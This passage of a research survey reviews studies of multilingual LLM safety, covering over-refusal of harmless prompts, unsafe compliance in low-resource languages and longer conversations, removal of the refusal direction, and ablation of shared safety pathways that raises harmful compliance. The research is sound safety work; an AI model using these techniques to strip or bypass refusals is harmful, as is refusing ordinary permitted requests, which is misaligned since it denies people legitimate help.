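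In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) looked for both kinds of error in 12 South Asian languages. Their team wrote 500 prompts, 125 of them harmless, about subjects such as caste, religion, gender, health and politics. Native speakers translated the prompts, for a total of 6,000. Ten models responded, and GPT-4o labelled each reply as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

A model's replies to all 12 versions of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time. This figure can be this low even when a model is mostly consistent, because one odd reply out of 12 breaks the match. If each reply independently had an 85% chance of receiving the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only 14% of the time. GPT-4o's labeling instructions also allowed an appropriate refusal to count as either "safe" or "refusal", so two identical refusals could count as a disagreement. A separate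 consistency score ranged from 58% for Mistral 7B to 85% for Grok-3.

Models refused about 4% to 9% of harmless prompts overall, but Mistral 7B refused 61.6% in Punjabi, 30.4% in Bengali and 24.0% in Odia. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri associate over-refusal with low-resource scripts. That association fits Mistral's results better than those of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, which refused harmless prompts most often in Hindi (33.6%), one of the better-resourced languages in the test.

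Mistral refused 35.3% of all prompts across languages, more than any other model, yet 45.5% of its replies were unsafe. Grok-3 refused 12.4% of prompts and gave unsafe replies to 1.0%. If the two models differed only in their thresholds for refusing, Mistral, which refused more, should have given fewer unsafe replies.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because GPT-4o was also instructed to count factual errors as unsafe. A small model that knows little Punjabi will make many factual errors that don't help anyone do harm. The 45.5% figure also combines all the languages, so it doesn't show that Mistral was both too strict and too permissive in the same language.

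Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, separate the ability to recognise harm from caution more cleanly, although they tested moderation systems, which score texts for harm, rather than chat models. They used harmful and harmless texts that share words, in 11 languages, and calculated how often a system scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one, which doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a text. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system was less accurate than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

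Changing the threshold can't fix a score that hardly separates harmful text from harmless text. One of the five systems had its highest rates of both false alarms and missed harmful text in the same language. Sabadin and colleagues also warn that an audit that counts only false alarms can make a system look fair in its weakest language, where it may recognise too little to flag much. Claude's LinguaSafe results in Thai and Arabic, by contrast, look more like the effect of a lower threshold.

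Even clear errors in both directions would not require separate associations. A single mechanism would make both errors if it received a weaker harm signal in the second language and had a lower threshold for refusing unfamiliar text. In the invented model, suppose that the harm signal in English is 7 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, with a threshold of 4. If the second language reduced the signal for harmful requests to 3 and the threshold to 2, the log-odds of refusal would be 1 for harmful requests and −2 for harmless ones, as in the last row of the table.

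### Changing the language of part of a request

Most audits translate the whole request, so they cannot show whether refusal depends on the language of the whole request or of particular parts. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* describes an October 2026 experiment that varied the language of each part separately. The researchers split each of 190 harmful requests into the output the user wants and the harmful activity involved. They put each part in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gave nine versions of each request, and left any remaining words in English.

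The main comparison used two versions of the same request, each with a different part translated into the same language. Which part is translated should matter little if a model judges the request as a whole, but it could matter a lot if refusal depends on particular words in a particular language.

In Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, the choice of part changed the refusal rate by about 5 percentage points in three comparisons and by less than 1 point in the fourth. None of these differences remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. GPT-5.4 mini showed differences of less than 2 points, but it refused at least 97% of requests in every version, which left little room for a difference.

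Mistral Small 4 was the exception. The choice of part changed its refusal rate by 13.7 points with Spanish but only 2.6 with Chinese. The Spanish result held after the correction, although the researchers added this model after seeing the first results.

Most of these estimates are consistent with refusals depending on the whole request, but the Spanish result suggests that one part can matter much more than the other. Particular words may not be the reason, because the two parts also differ in length, and translating the longer one puts more of the request into another language. A test on 50 harmless requests found no clear differences, but its estimates, which ranged from −8 to 6 points, were too imprecise to show whether the effect is specific to harmful requests.

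### Telling the explanations apart

Training experiments can help distinguish models that are too cautious from models that can't tell harmless requests from harmful ones. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, first asked five older chat models to explain each request before answering it. All five then complied with more of XSTest's harmless questions. Compliance by the 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1, for example, rose from 52% to 68%. Compliance with the unsafe questions rose from 0% to 1% in three models and fell from 2% to 1% in the other two. With rates this close to zero, we can't tell whether the explanations improved the models' judgement or only made them less cautious.

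The researchers then fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests paired with refusals. In one version of the data, GPT-4 had added an explanation before each refusal. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 complied with 64% of XSTest's harmless questions after training on plain refusals and 96% after training on refusals with explanations. In both cases, it complied with 1% of a separate set of harmful requests. If the explanations had simply made the model more likely to comply with any request, the same change in log-odds would have raised that 1% to about 12%.

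So caution alone doesn't explain this model's over-refusal. Training on plain refusals left it poor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which fits Kim and Kim's finding that stock apologies make models rely more on wording. But the model trained with explanations also wrote an explanation before answering a sensitive request, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning rather than from a different association learned in training.

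Poor discrimination could still come from a shared concept that reads unreliable cues or from separate associations. Three measurements would help to tell these apart from each other and from a cautious threshold:

| Measurement | Cautious threshold | Shared concept, unreliable cues | Separate associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of harmful requests and harmless look-alikes | Well separated | Overlapping | Overlapping where wording misleads |
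| Harmfulness signal when the model refuses a harmless request | Slightly raised | About as strong as for a harmful request | Weak, despite a strong refusal signal |
| Effect of an alarming word after translation | Similar if the threshold is the same | Similar if the model knows the word | Much weaker outside the training languages |

The evidence on the harmfulness signal is mixed. Zhao and colleagues used refusals of harmless requests to separate harmfulness from refusal, which suggests that models sometimes refuse harmless requests without a strong harmfulness signal. But the refusals in which the model treated an added word as part of the request look like misjudgements of harm. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita measured their common signal just before the reply, so it could reflect harmfulness, refusal or both.

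The most useful test for understanding the gaps between languages would be to repeat the single-word experiments, which were all in English, in a language that the model understands well but its safety data barely covers. If an alarming word had the same effect in that language, it would be acting through its meaning. If it had little effect, the model probably learned to link refusal to the English word itself.

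## Does refusal training in one language or on one topic spread to others?

Refusal training in one language usually makes a model refuse more in other languages too, but the effect varies by language. In the most detailed experiment, training a large model in English alone almost eliminated harmful answers in Spanish but left them at about 20% in Slovenian. Researchers know much less about whether refusal spreads from one kind of harm to another, because they have rarely left one kind out of training and then tested the model on it.

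### What the safety data cover

Most open datasets for language model safety are only in English. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 of them in *SafetyPrompts* (2024) and found that 113 were only in English, 10 were only in Chinese, and 16 combined English with at least one other language. This is weak evidence about what models learn from, since 112 of the datasets are only for evaluation and just six consist of good conversations meant for training.

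Outside English, safety datasets more often cover languages that already have plenty of text. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 papers whose datasets cover 111 languages. About 90% of the datasets include a language from the best-resourced of six classes, while 8% include one from the worst-resourced. The review gives no comparable totals for kinds of harm. The papers name and define harm categories so differently that their datasets are hard to merge.

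Total amounts of safety data can also hide gaps for particular combinations of language and harm. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined 20 datasets with material in Hausa, Swahili or French. Neither Hausa nor Swahili had any native-language coverage of self-harm or sexual content. Swahili fell between Hausa and French on most other measures, so a language's overall resources don't predict this gap. If learning to refuse depends on examples of each kind of harm in each language, models should be unusually weak on these two kinds of harm in both Hausa and Swahili.

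A dataset can have the same number of examples in every language and still cover harms unevenly. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) introduces RefusEU, a training set with 2,889 examples in each of 12 European languages. Five of its 14 harm categories, including weapons and violent crime, have 350 examples each per language and together make up 61% of the total. Hate has 48 examples per language and self-harm has 35.

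*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) avoids this imbalance by taking all its training requests from XSafety, which has the same number of requests in every category and language. However, this means XSafety is no longer a fair test of the trained models.

### Undisclosed training data

Developers of leading models publish no such counts. Few of the system reports that Yong and colleagues examined even mention multilingual safety training. To find out whether missing examples cause the weak cells in audits, researchers would need to know how many examples each cell had. A simple statistical model would be

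log-odds of refusal = *a*_L + *b*_c + *k* log(1 + *n*_Lc)

where *a*_L is the effect of the language, *b*_c is the effect of the harm category, and *n*_Lc is the number of training examples for that pairing. The logarithm reflects the assumption that each extra example adds less than the one before. A large *k* would mean that a cell depends heavily on its own examples, as the surface-association account predicts. A *k* near zero would mean that refusal spreads easily from other cells.

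Nobody outside the developer can estimate *k* without knowing *n*. If a model fails on tax fraud in Italian, the cause might be a lack of examples, poor recognition of that kind of harm, or a decision to allow borderline answers. If it refuses, it may have been trained on that combination of language and harm, or it may have generalised from others. Friedrich and colleagues therefore could only infer gaps in the safety data from the model's failures. Public weights don't solve this problem, since Meta released Llama 3's weights without its safety data.

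Researchers can get around this by studying models with public training data, such as the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested Olmo 3.1 on 200 harmful requests. The model complied with none of them in English but with 13.7% of the versions in other languages.

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), cited by Onuoha and colleagues, found that newer commercial models mostly refuse single harmful requests in low-resource languages. In longer conversations in the same languages, the models still often gave harmful replies, at rates of roughly 42% to 71% depending on the model and language. Onuoha and colleagues think developers fixed the weakness that was easy to benchmark. If so, training on single requests did not spread to conversations, but only the developers know what they trained on, so outside researchers can't confirm this.

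### Refusal training in 12 European languages

Because of this secrecy, researchers have to run their own training experiments. Early results were discouraging for refusal training, which Yong and colleagues say does not transfer well, unlike training against toxic text. They base this contrast partly on work from 2024, when Li and colleagues studied training against toxic text, and Shen and colleagues and Aakanksha and colleagues studied refusal training. Aakanksha and colleagues had people write attacks in eight languages and distinguished global harms from local ones, which depend on a particular culture. They also varied the proportion of safety examples in the training data.

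Krasnodębska and colleagues ran a more controlled test with RefusEU. They started with two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, from which others had already removed the refusal direction. They then trained the models with direct preference optimization. Each training example contained a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer, and training made the refusal more likely relative to the answer.

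The researchers compared four mixes of languages. They then tested each model on 1,400 new requests per language, 100 in each harm category. These are the average compliance rates, in per cent. "Higher" means English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and "lower" means Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian:

| Training data | Examples | 8B: higher | 8B: lower | 8B: all | 70B: higher | 70B: lower | 70B: all |
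|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 68.7 | 67.9 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 9.1 | 5.1 |
| Six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| All 12, balanced | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| *Meta's original model* | – | 2.0 | 18.5 | 10.3 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

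English training alone therefore had a large effect in every language. The paper concludes that such training is not enough for safety in other languages. This is true of the 70B model, which still complied with 13.5% of requests in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian. The log-odds of compliance fell by 7.3 in Spanish, 5.9 in Polish and only 2.4 in Slovenian.

Poor comprehension may explain some of this. Before training, the 70B model scored 3.7 out of 5 in Slovenian on simple harmless tasks such as rephrasing a sentence, its lowest score in any of the 12 languages. But it scored higher in Slovak than in Latvian or Lithuanian, and after English training it still complied more often in Slovak than in those two languages.

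The balanced mix had 12 times as many examples as the English one, so its better result in the 70B model could come from more data rather than more languages. The mix of six higher-resource languages, which had six times as much data as the English mix, reduced Slovenian compliance from 19.8% to 11.1%. Adding the other six languages only doubled the data, but reduced the rate to 1.5%. Examples in Slovenian and similar languages therefore seem to have helped more than the increase in data alone would explain. A stricter test would give every mix the same number of examples.

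The 8B model shows no such benefit. By Krasnodębska and colleagues' own averages, the balanced mix was the worst of the four for this model, although they describe it as the best for both models. Each average covers 16,800 requests, so sampling error can't explain a difference of a percentage point. Chance differences between training runs might explain it, but the researchers don't report any repeated runs.

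### Training in each language separately

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each language separately, always with the same number of examples. These are some of the compliance rates, in per cent:

| Trained in | English | Spanish | Czech | Slovenian | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 74.7 | 73.5 | 58.8 | 58.2 | 53.9 |
| English | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
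| Spanish | 6.6 | 0.8 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 23.8 |
| Czech | 10.5 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 6.1 | 18.8 |
| Slovenian | 18.2 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 18.9 |
| Latvian | 35.0 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 23.7 | 8.1 |

Across all 12 runs, compliance averaged 3.2% in the language of training and 10.3% in the others, compared with 59.4% before training, so most of the effect spread to other languages. If each language had separate links to refusal, training in Czech should have had little effect on compliance in Spanish.

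In seven of the 11 other languages, English examples improved refusal more than the same number of examples in the language itself. For Portuguese, compliance was 0.4% after English training and 4.9% after Portuguese training.

However, while English training worked well in Latvian, Latvian training left compliance at 35% in English. Poor ability in Latvian is a more likely reason than faulty training data. The model scored 1.7 out of 5 on the simple Latvian tasks before training, so it may have learned less about harm from Latvian examples. When a researcher checked 100 examples per language, only 63 of the Latvian answers that were meant to be harmful actually were. But the figure for French was also 63, and French training spread better than training in any language except English.

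Krasnodębska and colleagues also report that refusal spreads better between related languages. This holds for Spanish and Portuguese, but there are many exceptions. For example, training in French left compliance at 13.4% in Italian but only 1.9% in Slovak.

Some of the apparent spread in the 8B model probably reflects damage to its general abilities, since a model that answers most requests badly will also give few harmful answers. After English training, it replied to Slovak requests in Slovak only 23% of the time. Its average score on the harmless tasks in the six lower-resource languages fell from 2.1 to 1.1, where 1 is the lowest possible score.

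The evidence from Spanish and Portuguese is clearer, because the English-trained model almost always replied in the right language and scored 4.5 on harmless tasks in both. But these tasks did not resemble harmful requests, so they can't show whether the model had started refusing harmless requests that look harmful.

### Did the training restore an old mechanism?

Meta had trained the original Llama models to refuse. Removing the refusal direction disabled the last step in refusing but probably left most of the model's ability to recognise harm. The new training may have needed only to reconnect recognition to refusal, in which case a few thousand English examples could restore refusal in many languages. This would fit the intermediate account but provide little evidence about how a model first learns to refuse.

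English training did more than restore the 8B model's original level of safety. In the six lower-resource languages, the model complied with 3.3% of requests after this training, compared with 18.5% for Meta's original. This comparison gives the newly trained model an advantage, because the test requests came from the same process as its training requests, with the same harm categories and styles of attack.

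Pretrained models that have had no safety training provide a better test, because they have no old refusal mechanism to restore. Si and colleagues trained such models on 200 harmful requests paired with plain refusals. Falcon 40B then complied with 1% of the requests in each of two harmful sets, the 70B version of Llama 3 with 1% and 3%, and the 9B version of Gemma 2 with 4% and 7%. A model can therefore learn to refuse from very few examples, even without earlier safety training. Pretraining may already have taught the models to group different harms together, although the pretraining text could also have included refusals by other chatbots. These tests were in English, so they don't show whether the refusals would spread to other languages.

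*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) sets out a good design for testing that. It trains a base model on 60,000 ordinary instructions spread evenly over six languages, along with the safety data. If the instructions were mostly in English, a gap between languages could come from them rather than from the safety training. A comparison model gets another 20,000 ordinary instructions in place of the safety data. The study measures over-refusal, but the same design would work equally well for measuring how refusal spreads.

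The data that Neuwinger and colleagues released would also suit such a test. Their training set covers 44 languages, and one of their test sets covers 60. Comparing refusal rates in the 16 languages missing from the training set with rates in the other 44 would show whether refusal spreads to languages without safety examples, though it should spread more easily from 44 languages than from English alone.

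### Shared safety pathways

Studies of which parts of a network change during refusal training could help explain why refusal spreads. In earlier work, Zhang, Xie and colleagues found individual safety neurons shared across languages. *Who Bridges Safety?*, from August 2026, examines connections between neurons in adjacent layers.

The researchers picked out neurons that contributed strongly to refusals but not to ordinary replies. They linked two of these neurons if both tended to be active on the same harmful requests, or if changing one clearly changed the other. The links for a language form its safety pathways, and those also found in English are its shared pathways.

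To test whether refusal depends on the shared pathways, the researchers replaced the activity of the neurons in them with its average on harmless requests. In Qwen3-8B, this raised compliance with harmful requests in languages other than English from 32.5% to 91.7% on AdvBench-x. Doing the same to an equal number of random pathways left compliance almost unchanged, at 32.3%. In Llama 3.1, replacing the shared pathways' activity raised compliance from 31.4% to 52.7%.

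Switching off Qwen's full set of pathways raised compliance only to 82.7%, even though that set includes the shared ones. A larger intervention may also damage a model's ability to give harmful answers, so the size of these effects doesn't reliably indicate how much of refusal is shared.

The paper also works out when training in one language should help another. Let *g*_E be a list of how much a small increase in each of the model's parameters would worsen its English refusals, and *g*_L the same list for language *L*. A small training step of size η on English examples then changes the error in language *L* by about

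−η (*g*_E · *g*_L)

Suppose a model had only two parameters and *g*_E was (3, 1). If *g*_L was (2, 0), the dot product would be 6, and English training would help. If *g*_L was (−1, 3), the dot product would be zero, and English training would make no difference. On this analysis, examples in language *L* always reduce its error because they contribute a term proportional to −|*g*_L|², but English examples help only as far as the two languages need similar changes.

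The product is the same in both directions, so training in English should improve refusal in Latvian as much as training in Latvian improves it in English, but RefusEU's results are far from symmetrical. The formula covers only a single small training step, and full training evidently involves more.

To test transfer, the researchers trained only the neurons in the English pathways, using either English examples alone or English examples and their translations. These are the average compliance rates, in per cent:

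| Model and test | Before training | English examples only | English and other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B), AdvBench-x | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 2 (9B), MultiJail | 12.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 (8B), AdvBench-x | 22.8 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 (8B), MultiJail | 15.2 | 23.4 | 8.3 |

The paper concludes that English safety training does not carry over reliably to other languages, because Qwen's compliance rate on MultiJail was 23.4% after that training. The paper also reports a rate of 28.1% before training, but that figure comes from a comparison covering more languages, so we can't tell whether English training made the model safer or less safe on this test. Training all of Qwen's parameters on multilingual data was not enough to fix the problem either, as compliance was still 24.5%. The choice of parameters to train may have mattered as much as the choice of languages.

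In the other three rows, English examples alone achieved most of the improvement. For Gemma on MultiJail, they accounted for 84% of it.

The researchers also trained Gemma repeatedly, each time leaving out one of five languages and then testing the model in that language. Average compliance in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail. The drop was smallest in Afrikaans, where the rate was already low, and largest in Nepali, where it fell from 13.7% to 2.9%. The Nepali result is surprising because the researchers had suggested that languages with little pretraining data, such as Nepali, might need their own examples. In Bengali, compliance was 7.3% without Bengali examples and 4.1% with them.

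All the models in these tests already had safety training, so the results show that more training can strengthen refusal in languages it leaves out, but not how the models first learned to refuse in those languages.

### From one kind of harm to another

Ideally, researchers would test whether refusal spreads between topics by training a model to refuse every kind of harm except one, such as fraud, and then checking whether it also refuses to help with fraud. Such experiments are hard to find. Si and colleagues chose their 200 examples to cover every category, as is normal in safety training.

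*SafeSwitch* (2025) comes fairly close to testing whether refusal training on one topic spreads to others. It adds a component that produces refusals, trains it on one of two general safety benchmarks, SorryBench or TrustLLM, and tests it on requests from outside that benchmark. Both versions made the model safer than the original, and the one trained on SorryBench generalised better, probably because SorryBench has a wider variety of harmful requests. But the two benchmarks are likely to overlap in topic, so the new requests may not involve new kinds of harm. The training also changed only how the model refuses, so the component could rely on the rest of the model to recognise harms missing from the training data.

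RefusEU could provide better evidence, because its training set is much less evenly divided among categories than its test set. If models learned to refuse each category only from its own examples, they should do worse on self-harm, which has 35 training examples per language, than on weapons, which has 350. Krasnodębska and colleagues publish the number of examples in each category but not the results by category.

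The averages still limit how badly the model could have done in any one category. After English training, the 70B model gave only about three harmful answers to the 1,400 Spanish requests. Even if all three concerned self-harm, it would have complied with just 3% of the Spanish self-harm requests. Its training included 35 self-harm examples in English and none in Spanish. The same limit applies to hate, which had 48 examples. We don't know how often the model answered these requests before training, so the improvement might have been small. But it clearly didn't need many examples for each combination of language and harm to refuse.

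The model's results in Slovenian would be more informative. It gave about 277 harmful answers in that language, and these must have come from at least three of the 14 categories. If most were in the categories with the fewest English examples, the model would seem to learn refusal separately for each kind of harm. If they were spread evenly, a general weakness in Slovenian would be the better explanation.

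RefusEU's models also improved on tests of toxic text, whose prompts differ from requests for help with a crime. Before this training, the 8B model gave harmful replies to around a fifth of the test prompts, and every training mix reduced the average to below 4%. This suggests that refusal training also affects replies to prompts in other formats. The training data included some hate and defamation, however, so the tests didn't cover an entirely new kind of harm.

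Culture-specific harms also test how far refusal spreads. Neuwinger and colleagues removed the harmful words from English requests, translated the rest, and filled the gaps with either general terms or local ones, such as the name of a local extremist group. If models had learned to link refusal to particular names in English data, they should have complied with the local versions more often. On the 200-request benchmark, seven of eight models complied with them less often on average. Llama 3.3's compliance rate was 2.6% for the local versions and 5.3% for the general ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers made local versions only where a local term suited the request, and a real group's name may make the harm more obvious. Some individual local requests also succeeded where the general versions had failed.

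Refusals can spread to harmless requests too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests, then removed the harmful parts of those requests, leaving material such as an ordinary event or a plea for help. The models often refused what was left, but they refused less often as the researchers reworded it to differ more from the training requests. The surface-association account predicts this result, though the models may also have learned a general concept.

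Neuwinger and colleagues' method could weaken those links. Filling the same gaps with harmless terms produces a harmless request worded almost identically to the harmful one, so a model trained on both can't tell them apart by the wording they share. They report that training on their data reduced both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests. However, human raters agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels.

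No study appears to have left both a language and a kind of harm out of refusal training and then tested them together. Such a test would show whether the effects of a new language and a new harm add. In an invented example, a trained model has log-odds of refusal of 4 for a familiar harm in a familiar language, and changing either the language or the harm lowers this to 3. If the effects add, changing both should lower the log-odds to 2, which is a refusal rate of 88%. A rate of 50% would mean that refusal spreads to a new language or a new harm, but much less often to the two combined.

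Researchers could test this with little change to RefusEU. It has 100 test requests in each of its 168 cells, and they could leave out self-harm in every language by removing 35 examples per language.
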